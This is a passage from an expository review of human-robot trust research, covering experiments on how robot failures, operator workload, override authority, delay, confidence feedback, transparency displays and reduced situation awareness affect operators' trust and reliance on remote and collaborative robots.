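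The finding resembles a prediction from the plant studies. Lee and Moray's equation uses the joint performance of the operator and the automation, so it also predicts that an operator who runs the pumps badly by hand will come to trust the automation less.

### Less trust, more autonomy

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, went back to the slalom data to look for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without a questionnaire. They counted mode changes in the three kinds of run and checked whether a spoken warning had prompted each one.

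| When reliability dropped | Mode changes | Prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| Middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Of the 400 mode changes, 361 (about 90%) did not follow a warning. Wrong turns may still have influenced switching more than this figure suggests. A participant who leaves autonomy and later returns has switched twice but needs no warning to return, so even if a warning had prompted every departure, only about half of all switches would have followed one. Participants could also see the robot start to turn the wrong way and take over before the message played. Still, the share of switches that followed a warning was only 10%, far below half, so people probably changed modes for many reasons besides the last announced error, such as a difficult gate or a pause in the secondary task.

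Kaniarasu and colleagues then looked only at switches that a warning had prompted. People responded slowest when the drop came early, and they had also received more warnings before switching. This seems to contradict the earlier result that they took twice as long to leave autonomy after a drop in the middle. The new analysis doesn't overturn that result, because it covers at most 39 switches and measures response time from the latest warning. But together the two analyses leave it unclear whether an early drop makes people react faster or slower.

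Most surprisingly, participants who accumulated more warnings before switching responded more slowly to the latest one (r = 0.475), trusted the robot less (r = −0.40) and spent more of the run in full autonomy (r = 0.42). They appear to have relied on the robot the most despite having good reason to distrust it.

Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't tell the robot's failures from their own, so they choose whichever mode is easier. This is possible, particularly for someone busy with a second task who hears only that there have now been six wrong turns. But participants had chosen the mode, so they knew whether they or the robot had been driving, and they could read the labels on the boxes to see which way the robot should have gone.

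High workload is a simpler explanation. The researchers designed the task so that people would need autonomy, and Lewis and colleagues cite other studies in which busy people over-relied on automation. A participant could think poorly of the robot, know exactly which errors it had made, and still let it drive because otherwise she would lose the pay for the secondary task. Lee and Moray's equation for control allocation has no term for this.

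Everyone had the same tasks, so workload alone doesn't explain why people with more warnings used more autonomy. The way Kaniarasu and colleagues counted warnings may explain it. They reset the count to zero at every switch, so a participant who stays in autonomy for a long time collects more warnings than one who leaves after the first, even if the robot makes the same mistakes for both. The participant who stays also sees more of the robot's wrong turns, which is a good reason to trust it less. Staying in autonomy could therefore produce both correlations by itself.

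The correlations also don't show that the people who trusted the robot least used its autonomy most. If two variables correlate with a third at −0.40 and 0.42, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −1 to 0.66, so people who trusted the robot more might even have used its autonomy more.

Two small changes to the experiment would help decide between the explanations. If the spoken message also named who had made the error, confused participants should start switching out of autonomous mode, while overloaded ones should stay in it. If the researchers dropped the secondary task but kept the original message, the overloaded participants should switch. Neither result would show that staying was misuse, since these participants might have made more wrong turns than the robot if they had driven in shared mode while doing their other tasks.

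### Do people notice?

In the slalom, a voice told participants about every mistake. Most operators don't get this feedback, so they have to infer the robot's reliability from a handful of successes and failures. Suppose a robot normally takes 90% of its turns correctly, but only 70% in a smoky corridor. After six turns in the smoke, there is a 42% chance that the operator has seen at most one mistake, which would be ordinary for a robot at 90%.

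Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, tested how well people notice and understand changes in a robot's reliability. Twenty students wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, taking four seconds per object. The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of them correctly. Students pressed a button when they understood how reliable the robot was, and its reliability then either changed immediately to one of the other values or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident about the new level. They then reported whether reliability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each student did this 27 times, with ten extra trials mixed in so that they wouldn't learn the three values.

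Participants were right in 66.7% of trials when reliability had changed by 50 percentage points and in 47.9% when it had changed by 25. When reliability hadn't changed, they were right in only 36.1%, hardly better than picking one of the three answers at random, and in the rest they reported a change that hadn't happened. They did worst with a robot that stayed at 50%, judging it correctly in 23.3% of trials, presumably because that level of reliability produces the most misleading runs of successes or failures by chance.

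The students decided early, after a median of five to seven objects. Furuya and colleagues calculate that someone who counted successes could have done better. When reliability rose from 50% to 75%, for example, the robot would succeed on at least four of six objects 83.1% of the time, but students recognised the rise in only half of the trials. The comparison is a little unfair because a robot that stayed at 50% would also get four or more right in 34% of cases, so someone counting successes would often report a rise that hadn't happened. The students also had to estimate the starting level first, from a few objects. Students who watched for longer were right more often, so impatience explains at least some of the errors.

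Operators took about as long to notice a decline in reliability as an improvement, and a large change as a small one. So if they leave autonomy faster than they return to it, the reason is probably not that they notice declines sooner. A simpler explanation is that an operator who has switched to another mode no longer sees how the robot drives by itself, as in Gao and Lee's model.

These results also make it harder to interpret a trust rating that stays level while the robot gets worse. The operator may have forgiven the decline or failed to notice it. The slalom team later found that people trusted the robot more when they knew less about its situation, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants. One possible reason is that they missed its errors.

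### Blaming the robot, oneself or the light

An operator who notices an error still has to decide what caused it. If she blames the robot, she should trust it less everywhere. If she blames the dark corridor, she should trust the robot less in dark corridors but as much as before in lit rooms. If she blames herself, her self-confidence should fall while her trust in the robot stays the same.

People sometimes judge a robot too harshly. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) had 12 people walk beside a small robot and drive it through mazes of one-way arrows taped to a tarpaulin, while a tablet on the robot displayed directions. An experimenter secretly chose the directions, which were good in the first and last runs and bad in the two between. Trust dipped when the advice was bad and recovered afterwards, as in the plant studies, though with so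 few people the dip wasn't statistically significant. One participant concentrated so hard on driving that they went the wrong way, then gave the robot low ratings for heading in the wrong direction, even though it had been recommending the shortest route. Another participant, who had worked with robots, blamed neither himself nor the robot and assumed that the researchers had programmed it to mislead him.

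Some people blame themselves when a robot makes a mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had people solve puzzles with a robot that sometimes put a piece in the wrong place. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Another thought a failed grasp could be mistaken for a mechanical problem, and a third interpreted a long pause as processing time.

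None of these experiments, including the slalom, gave participants a visible reason to blame the surroundings. The slalom robot misread codes that looked the same as the ones it read correctly. Chiou and colleagues came closest, because their operators could see the noise in the laser readings. The researchers asked operators how far they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time, but not what they thought had gone wrong.

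This gap is serious because a robot's surroundings were supposed to be what set it apart from a pump. A researcher could have one group of operators watch a robot fail in a dark corridor and another group watch it fail equally often in a lit one, then send it into a lit room. The first group should trust it more in that room. If they do, a model would need a separate level of trust for each kind of place. This would extend Lee and See's idea of functional specificity from the robot's functions to its surroundings. Otherwise, the model could treat the environment simply as something that changes the robot's success rate.

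### Slips, freezes and wrong objects

The slalom robot could fail in only one way. Two experiments from 2026 compared several kinds of failure, using robot arms.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). This score is closer to a measure of reliance than a questionnaire would be, because participants could lose money on their bets.

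Eleven groups of about 30 people each watched a different first video. Five groups saw a failure, five saw the same failure followed by a success, and one saw an immediate success. Everyone then watched two successes. The table gives the average change in the score after the first video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
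| Reached for the bottle, froze and withdrew | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | | +1.31 |

Clumsiness seems to have lowered trust in the robot more than confusion did. One participant reasoned that the arm was clearly capable because it had moved the stapler successfully, though it might not choose the right object. However, the statistical evidence that the failures differed is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for three tests). The flask is also a poor example of a failure, because 42% of those who saw it thought the robot had done what it was supposed to. When the robot succeeded later in the same video, the score no longer differed reliably between kinds of failure, or between robots that failed first and those that succeeded at once.

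Two more successes restored most of the lost trust. After the first video, people who had seen only a failure scored 2.76 points lower than everyone else. By the end the gap was 0.70 points (3.88 compared with 4.58), about a quarter of its original size. Lee and Moray's equation predicts the same general course but a faster recovery, with only about a tenth of the loss remaining two good trials after a one-trial fault. The comparison is rough because a trial in the plant lasted much longer than a video, and because many final scores were so close to the maximum that the real gap may have been wider.

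Whether people ended up trusting the robot arm too much depends on what they assumed at the start. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put its chance of succeeding again at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes. Both are above 50%, so the 95% of participants who finally backed the robot with a confidence of at least 3 chose sensibly. However, a score of 3.88 out of 5 looks rather high for a 60% chance.

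Tabatabaei and colleagues tested the effect of repeated robot failures. In a laboratory in Melbourne, 54 people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place shapes like those in a wooden puzzle on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure all three times, and the other 36 saw each type once.

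Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.66 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. The second and third failures didn't reliably lower it further. In the plant, trust under a continuing fault kept falling until the sixth trial, but that fault was always present, whereas this robot completed a puzzle without mistakes between failures.

On average, trust fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it made a mixture of failures, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36). The paper's summary nevertheless reports it as a finding. Only ratings of the robot's intelligence differed significantly. They were lower for the mixture after the second failure, but that difference had disappeared by the third. The idea is reasonable, since people can plan around a robot that always fails in the same way. Testing it properly would take more than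 the 18 people in this study's smaller group.

Other effects were much clearer. Participants who had seen all three failures judged the misplaced piece and the empty grasp more severe than the freeze, and severe failures lowered trust more. Trust also depended on how severe the previous failure had been. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that a severe failure does most harm after a mild one, because people have come to expect only small problems, but the test for that combination wasn't significant (p = 0.19). After a misplaced piece or an empty grasp, trust was higher if the robot apologised, whether it then corrected the error or only suggested that something might have gone wrong, but an apology made no reliable difference after a freeze.

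Freezing was the second most damaging failure in the videos but the mildest in the puzzles, probably because the arm in the video froze and then gave up, while the one in Melbourne paused and then placed its piece. The results also differed for wrong choices. In the videos, putting the wrong object in the bin hardly lowered the bets, but a wrong piece in the puzzle got in the way of the participant's next move, and some people worried that it would cause more trouble later. For the operator of a search robot, "wrong turn" may therefore be too broad a category, since a turn into a dead end delays her by a minute, while one that takes the robot out of radio range could mean losing it.

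## How does the interface change trust and reliance?

During a 2002 run, a rescue robot stopped because its sensors had detected a sheet of clear Plexiglas. Clear plastic is hard to see on camera, so the operator probably saw an open path and a robot that had stopped for no apparent reason. The frustrated operator took manual control and drove the robot through the sheet.

The robot stopped correctly, and a more reliable robot would have stopped in the same place. A message warning of the obstacle just ahead might have prevented the crash. Preventing the operator from overriding the robot would also have prevented it, but then the robot would get stuck whenever its sensors registered smoke as a wall.

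A "better interface" can therefore mean one that makes it easier to steer the robot and change modes, or one that shows the result of a command sooner. It can also mean one that gives the operator more authority to override the robot, or reveals more about what the robot has detected and why it is acting as it is. Any of these can change reliance without changing trust, and some can raise trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

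### Ease of use

Researchers who study why people adopt new technology often start from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis and colleagues published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a system if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. Yagoda (2013) argued in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* that such models leave out barriers like danger and lack of trust, which matter for military robots.

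Timothy Johns, a US Navy senior chief, was clearing bombs in Baquba, Iraq, when he walked into a house to check a suspicious pile and found two pipe bombs under the stairs. They exploded as he turned to leave. He later said he hadn't sent the robot because people had already been walking around there and because its reliability inside buildings was "sporadic". His trust in the robot may have been well calibrated, but he could still have gone in himself if it had failed, so trying it first might have been worthwhile.

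In Yagoda's main experiment, 329 people recruited online read profiles of six real ground robots. Each profile had a photograph, the manufacturer's specifications, a level of risk, and a star rating that supposedly came from experienced operators. Yagoda varied the star rating to create low, medium and high trust. Participants then rated each robot for six tasks, three that suited it and three that didn't, on effectiveness, usefulness, ease of use and how likely they would be to use it. Fifty other online participants had decided which tasks suited which robot, so "suited" reflects lay opinion.

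The average rating for ease of use was 75.7 when the robot suited the task and 56.8 when it didn't. Nobody had touched the controls, and a robot has the same controls whatever its task, so these ratings probably reflect a general impression of the robot. The four ratings were also closely correlated, and Yagoda added them into one score, so her results can't show how an easy interface alone affects acceptance.

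A better reputation, shown as a high rather than a low star rating, raised the combined score from 286 to 335 for suitable robots and from 198 to 261 for unsuitable ones. The gap between suitable and unsuitable robots shrank from 88 points to 74, so people distinguished less well between them when the ratings were high. When the risk was high, participants were about as willing to use an unsuitable robot with many stars (263) as a suitable one with few (267). When the risk was low, they clearly preferred the suitable one (304 compared with 259). These scores measure intentions rather than behaviour, and Yagoda assumed that stars produce trust. But the results suggest that raising trust can lead to misuse if it doesn't also help people see what a robot is for.

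To test ease of use itself, an experimenter would need people to operate a robot. One group might switch to autonomy with a button and another through three menus, with the same software driving for both groups. People with the button should switch more often, even if trust stays the same. Making manual control easier, such as with a more comfortable joystick, could lead people to use autonomy less.

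### Authority to override

In the 2009 paper by Desai, Stubbs, Steinfeld and Yanco, 176 respondents to a survey about automated parking ranked ways of parking by how uncomfortable they would feel. The mean discomfort rank was 3.19 for a system they could override and 5.04 for one they couldn't. The difference is large, but ranks don't show how uncomfortable people would be, and the respondents were imagining the situation. The survey also didn't measure calibration. An override makes parking safer if drivers use it when the car is about to hit something, but more dangerous if they interrupt a sound manoeuvre, as the operator did at the Plexiglas.

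In an experiment with a real robot, people trusted it more when they had less control. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people guide a robot arm in the next room along a wavy line for ten seconds at a time, while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. They saw the arm only as a computer image. The software blended their commands with the robot's own:

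command = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × person's command

Pan and colleagues compared low robot autonomy (γ = 0.2) with high autonomy (γ = 0.8), on a scale from full human control at 0 to full robot control at 1. They didn't tell participants the setting, but participants noticed the difference. Average tracking error fell from 2.16 cm under low autonomy to 0.83 cm under high autonomy, and trust rose clearly on both the performance items of the MDMT and a single-question measure.

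The robot's commands were highly accurate at both settings, and only their weight in the blend changed. If participants were rating the robot's competence, at least one set of ratings must have been badly calibrated. They seem to have judged the robot by the combined result, which at γ = 0.2 was mostly their own work. Trust was lower when tracking errors were larger (r = −0.56), though this correlation pools both settings and so partly repeats the main result. Participants may instead have understood "the robot" to mean the whole device, arm and handle together, in which case it was reasonable for their ratings to follow its performance.

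Participants may also have made less effort when the robot had most of the control. If the robot's share had been perfect and the person's errors had stayed the same, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 would have cut the tracking error to 25% of its original value, but it fell only to 39%. Less careful steering would explain the difference, but so would a small error in the arm's movements at both settings.

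Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have preferred the better performance. An experimenter could check this by adding errors to the robot's commands at γ = 0.8 until the arm strayed from the line as much as it did at 0.2. If trust still rose, less control would be a plausible cause.

The parking survey and the tracking experiment are compatible, because having an override is different from having a large share of the control. A driver may never use the override and still be glad to have it. Participants in the tracking task always had some control but could not take all of it, and they were guiding an arm along a line rather than parking their own car. They had also watched the robot succeed, while the survey's respondents were predicting how they would feel.

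An interface can also give the robot authority over the person. Chiou and colleagues simulated a disaster in which half of the participants used a robot that could switch between manual driving and autonomy by itself, while the others made every switch themselves. The software switched modes when the robot's motion differed too much from its planner's expected motion. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced each switch, and the operator could switch back.

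Average trust was 4.71 out of 5 when the robot could switch modes and 4.39 when it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Over the five trials, trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 when the robot could switch modes, a small but significant increase. It rose by a similar amount in the other group, from 4.35 to 4.55, but that increase wasn't significant. These results are weak evidence that sharing authority makes trust grow faster, and somewhat better evidence that operators can tolerate a robot that takes over, at least when they have practised with it and can take control back.

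Personality may also matter. Among people who made every mode switch themselves, those who believed more strongly that they controlled events in their own lives trusted the robot less (ρ = −0.67). Chiou and colleagues found no such correlation when the robot could switch modes too. They suggest that people who feel solely responsible for the outcome may find it harder to hand over the task. Each group had only ten people, so the link is still a hypothesis.

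Both groups spent nearly 80% of the time in autonomous mode. In the group whose robot could switch modes, this percentage isn't a clean measure of reliance, because the software made some of the choices. An operator who never touches the switch may be content with the robot's decisions or may not have noticed that she could reverse them. To measure reliance, the researchers would need to log who started each switch and how often the operator reversed the robot's switches. The trust questions also didn't separate the robot's navigation from its choice of mode, and an operator could easily trust one more than the other.

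### Delay

If a robot moves at half a metre per second and its operator sees the result of each command one second late, the robot travels half a metre before she can react. She can drive more slowly, or move a little, stop and wait for the picture. Both make manual driving less attractive. The delay affects autonomous driving much less because the robot's software reads its sensors on board, without waiting for the radio link.

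Delay should therefore increase reliance by lowering self-confidence, even if trust stays the same. In the earlier example with invented weights, an operator with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 5 left 70% of control to the automation. If delay lowers her self-confidence to 3, the equation for control allocation predicts she will eventually leave 90% to the automation.

But she may also blame the robot when it keeps rolling for a second after she releases the stick, particularly if nothing on the screen shows that the link is slow. If her trust also drops from 7 to 5, the equation predicts that she will still leave 70% to the automation. Someone who looked only at the log of her mode changes would conclude that delay made no difference, although both her trust and her self-confidence had fallen.

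Delay also makes an override less useful, because the operator sees the robot's mistake late and her correction takes time to arrive. Over a bad link, a stop button may mostly reassure her and do little to protect against mistakes.

Pan and colleagues kept delay to a minimum and suggested that future experiments use more realistic delays. Their set-up would suit such a test because it already measures trust and workload at different levels of shared control. An experimenter could delay the link by half a second or a second, leave the robot's accuracy unchanged, and ask participants separately about their trust in the robot and their self-confidence. Showing half the participants the current delay would test whether people stop blaming the robot once they know the link is delayed.

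### Showing the robot's confidence

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied how feedback about the robot's confidence affected trust and control allocation. They used the version of the slalom experiment with trust ratings during the run.

They found that trust has inertia, as it did in the pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray's equation shows how inertia could make a questionnaire given after the run miss the effect of an early failure. Suppose trust has settled at 9.1 with ten trials left. Performance stays at 80%, but a fault of code 3 occurs in three of them. If these are the first three trials, trust falls to 6.3 but returns to 9.1 by the end, so the questionnaire misses the drop. If they are the last three, the final rating is 6.3.

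Averaged over all ten trials, however, trust is 8.2 with the early fault and 8.4 with the late one. The early fault lowers the average more because trust is still recovering during the next several trials, whereas recovery from the late fault happens after the run ends. Some of the effect of early failures may therefore come from inertia alone, even if first impressions carry no special weight.

Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how participants divided control with the robot, independently of trust. This is the clearest evidence so far that an interface can change reliance other than by changing trust. The earlier example of the operator shows why this is plausible. She knows that the robot gets eight turns in ten right and that she gets nine. If a warning light comes on before three of the ten turns, including both of those the robot would get wrong, she can drive those three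 herself and leave the other seven to the robot. On average they will get 9.7 turns right, better than either would alone. She has no reason to change her overall trust in the robot, because it is as good as she thought.

The light has to be accurate, though. If it came on before three turns at random, the same strategy would yield 8.3 correct turns, and she would do better to drive the whole way. An accurate light is easier to arrange in a laboratory, where researchers schedule the robot's wrong turns and know when its confidence should be low. In a ruin, a robot that mistakes a mirror for a corridor may have high confidence in a wrong turn.

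To judge whether feedback improves calibration, a researcher needs to compare trust with performance from moment to moment, because an average over the whole run can hide errors in both directions. An operator who trusts the robot too much in smoke and too little in clear air may have the right level of trust on average. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), a short companion paper, describes measures for this comparison.

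According to the project's final report on Grantome, status feedback can improve trust in a robot but increases the operator's workload. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2013 result, because trust can change even if the change in control allocation is independent of it. Feedback could raise trust because people like knowing what the robot is doing, and separately prompt them to take over when its confidence is low. The report summarises several experiments, so the two findings may not come from the same one.

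A warning gives the operator a reason to take over, but watching for warnings adds workload and uses attention she needs for driving. If she also has a secondary task, she may stay in autonomy despite a warning light, much like the slalom participants who heard about repeated wrong turns and didn't switch. A display that interrupts only when confidence is low might suit her better than one she has to watch constantly.

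Repeated ratings have a similar drawback, because answering them takes attention from the robot. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people an unobtrusive slider that they could move whenever they liked. Participants commanded a remote robot arm that picked up and stowed items in a simulated space station, and its performance varied from trial to trial. The researchers then modelled how various factors changed the chance that a person would give a rating at each moment. The timing matters because when someone hasn't moved the slider for five minutes, her trust may have stayed the same, or she may have been too busy to report a change.

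### Showing reasons, plans and uncertainty

A confidence light doesn't explain why the robot is unsure. For interfaces that reveal more, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels, based partly on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 covers the robot's current state, its goals and what it proposes to do.
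- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

At the Plexiglas, a level 1 message might have been that the robot had stopped while moving forward, which the operator already knew. Level 2 would have added that its sensors had detected an obstacle, and level 3 would have added a prediction that it would hit the obstacle if it continued. Level 2 would probably have been enough. These levels don't have to build on each other, unlike Endsley's. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need the proposed action and its likely outcome but not the reasoning.

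Transparency should lower people's trust in a robot when the interface reveals that the robot is unreliable. The aim is for people to accept the robot's correct decisions and override its wrong ones.

Suppose a robot proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are good. With a plain display, the operator accepts 74 good routes and 16 bad ones. She rejects the other 4 bad routes, so 78 of her decisions are correct. With a display that also shows the robot's reasons, she accepts 76 good routes and 4 bad ones, which makes 92 correct decisions. The second display improves her decisions even though she accepts fewer routes, 80 instead of 90, and may trust the robot less.

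Chen and colleagues classify accepting a correct suggestion as calibrated trust and accepting a wrong one as overtrust. By that rule, someone who accepts every suggestion has calibrated trust whenever the robot is right. A researcher can distinguish that person from a careful operator only by observing many decisions and counting how often each accepts a wrong suggestion.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a US Army Research Laboratory test of the model with a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. The researchers divided 45 students into three groups of 15, all of whom saw the vehicle as an icon moving along a fixed path on a map. The first group had only status icons for the vehicle's battery, mechanics, communications and perception, coloured green, yellow or red. The second group also saw zones where shelling,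 radio jamming or rough ground might cause trouble, and zones where conditions were good. The third group saw all of this plus the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route, and zones appeared fainter where the information was uncertain.

Each student watched six scenarios and answered questions about what was happening. They rated their trust before and after the experiment on a modified Jian scale and on a short version of Schaefer's percentage scale. The table gives the average scores.

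| Display | Jian-based scale, before and after | Schaefer's scale, before and after | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 → 52.7 | 65.6 → 65.3 | 38.1 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 → 60.7 | 75.3 → 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 → 60.1 | 73.8 → 73.0 | 41.4 |

On the Jian-based scale, trust rose only in the group that saw zones without predictions. The changes differed between the groups overall (p = 0.045), but no pairwise comparison was significant. On Schaefer's scale, the changes did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.68). Before using the displays, the status-only group already scored about eight to ten percentage points below the others on Schaefer's scale, so its lower final score is poor evidence that its display reduced trust.

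The displays had little effect on situation awareness either. The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions that they could all answer from their screens and that Boyce and colleagues kept in the analysis. An overall test suggested some difference between the groups, but they did not differ significantly on any single question. People who could see the hazard zones did much better on questions about them, but this shows only that they could read the display. Workload was slightly but not significantly higher with the fullest display.

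Even a clear increase in trust would not have shown better calibration, because Boyce and colleagues didn't vary the vehicle's reliability and so couldn't test whether trust changed with it. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, since participants couldn't take over or choose another route. A better test would make the vehicle choose badly in some scenarios and let participants stop it. A useful display would increase the difference between good and bad scenarios, both in trust and in how often participants intervened.

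The same test would help with explanations of surprising behaviour. If a robot leaves its planned route and the screen shows that it is avoiding a hole, an operator may trust it as much as before, and she should. But if the robot has mistaken a shadow for a hole, a convincing explanation may stop her from correcting it. Experiments in which every explanation is true can't show whether people would notice a false one.

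Some researchers have varied the amount of transparency during the task. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, models a person's trust and workload together. A control policy uses estimates of both to set how much the interface reveals, and the dissertation tests such policies with people. The goal is to improve task performance, which is more sensible than aiming to raise trust. For example, an operator with time to spare might see the robot's full reasoning, while one with two robots in trouble might see only what each will do next. The approach depends on good estimates, however, because software that misclassifies a confused operator as busy will hide the reasoning she needs.

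Transparency can also mean showing what the robot has understood of a person's instructions. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, by Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues, participants used physical markers, augmented reality or a map to mark areas of a room that a robot had to stay out of. The robot could then confirm the area by driving around it, or the interface could show it as a virtual fence or on the map. The researchers distinguish between trusting that the robot knows where the area is and being confident that it can avoid it. A virtual fence is good evidence that the robot knows where the area is but very little evidence that it can avoid it, because a robot can display a perfect boundary and still skid across it. An interface that raised both ratings equally would therefore be making people too confident.

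### Responsive dialogue

For robots that talk, conversation is part of the interface. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people worked with a small social robot to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was. The social robot handled its side of the conversation without help from a human operator. One version offered guidance and encouragement when it inferred that someone was hesitating or frustrated. The other answered questions, gave basic guidance and briefly checked in after long silences.

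The mystery had two parts. In the first, participants had five minutes to identify the thief among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. The robot had the answer, and participants couldn't solve this part without it. In the second, they had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs. The robot didn't have the solution and couldn't read the logs, so it could offer only general advice about them.

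When spoken communication worked well enough, people trusted the responsive robot significantly more, but they weren't reliably more accurate. This trust advantage shrank as communication got worse. The breakdowns harmed people's feelings about the robot more than their judgements of its reliability.

A robot can help in ways other than improving accuracy, and someone who got useful encouragement had some reason to expect the robot to help again, so extra trust without extra accuracy isn't necessarily overtrust. The study was also small, and dropouts and scheduling problems meant that the final groups weren't fully random. It therefore can't establish whether participants trusted the responsive robot too much or the neutral one too little.

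The second task would be a good test of this. The responsive robot knew far less in that task than in the first, but it could sound just as helpful. Well-calibrated participants should trust its suggestions about the location less than its answers about the suspects, and check those suggestions against the logs. If the friendlier dialogue made this difference in trust smaller, it would be raising trust while making calibration worse. A researcher could have the robot make a few plausible but wrong suggestions and count how often people in each group followed them.

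## What happens to trust when the operator knows less about the robot's situation?

The researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University who built the slalom course also gave one group of participants a worse interface, to lower their situation awareness. This group trusted the robot more.

Holly Yanco, Munjal Desai, Jill Drury and Aaron Steinfeld describe the experiment in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). The normal interface showed images from front and rear cameras, a map with the robot's position, and the distances to nearby objects. The researchers modified it to lower operators' awareness, though they don't say how in the chapter. The task, the two driving modes and the drops in reliability were the same as in the original slalom.

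Compared with people who used the normal interface, these participants trusted the robot more, used full autonomy more and switched modes more often. They also took longer to finish and reported a higher workload. They rated the robot's performance lower, although its actual performance didn't differ significantly. The differences in behaviour and ratings were all statistically significant, but the chapter doesn't give their sizes.

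The comparison is also weaker than it would be in a single experiment, because participants weren't randomly assigned to an interface. The team ran the experiment with the normal interface first and used its results as a baseline. People who signed up later may have been more trusting to begin with, which could explain the rise in trust, but probably not the longer times and heavier workload as well.

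### Why would trust rise?

Yanco and colleagues hadn't expected trust to rise. Their explanation is that the robot was difficult to drive by hand, so people with a poor view of the course relied more on its autonomy, which raised their trust. The robot was about 70 centimetres wide and had to pass through 90-centimetre gaps, so someone with a poor view would understandably prefer to let the software steer.

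Here reliance would lead to trust, whereas in the standard models trust leads to reliance. This could happen because people who use autonomy see it succeed, as in Gao and Lee's model, or because they like to think well of a choice they have already made.

Two other results from the same project make this explanation less convincing. Across the experiments, trust and control allocation weren't directly correlated, which Yanco and colleagues describe as a main difference between robots and earlier automation. And when the team made the driving easier in one experiment, trust didn't change and people didn't go back to driving by hand. If difficult driving raises reliance and then trust, both should have fallen. The researchers suspect that participants used their spare attention to supervise the robot better.

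Another possible explanation, that participants with the worse interface missed some of the robot's errors, doesn't fit their lower ratings of its performance, since missing errors should have raised those ratings. In the original slalom, a voice also announced every wrong turn, and if the researchers kept the voice, participants probably didn't miss the most important errors. Yanco and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the robot lower because it gave them too little information. Someone could think a robot is bad at showing her where it is and still trust it to get through a gap.

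The extra reliance seems to have been mostly sensible, because the best strategy on this course was to use full autonomy most of the time, and participants with poor awareness came closer to doing that. But they didn't do better overall. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) report in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* that poor awareness reduced task performance even when the automation was working reliably. Participants also had to search the walls for signs representing victims, and autonomy doesn't help with that if the operator can't tell what she is looking at.

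Yanco and colleagues advise against deliberately reducing operators' situation awareness to make them use autonomy, unless it is absolutely necessary. Such a case is hard to think of, since a message recommending autonomy would be simpler and safer. Yanco and colleagues also advise designers to suspend less important tasks while awareness is low, and to teach operators that low awareness doesn't necessarily mean the robot is performing badly.

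The last piece of advice fits the slalom better than a damaged building. In the slalom, the researchers controlled the interface and the robot's reliability separately. In a real building, the smoke that obscures the operator's camera view may also interfere with the robot's laser. The operator should then expect more errors when the view is bad, and one who had learned to ignore a bad view would trust the robot too much.

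### Missing half of the errors

Even if missed errors don't explain the slalom result, they could easily raise trust in a robot whose errors nobody announces. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A robot takes the correct turn 80 times in 100. Its operator notices a share *d* of its errors and assumes that every other turn was correct. To her, the robot's reliability seems to be:

perceived reliability = 1 − 0.2*d*

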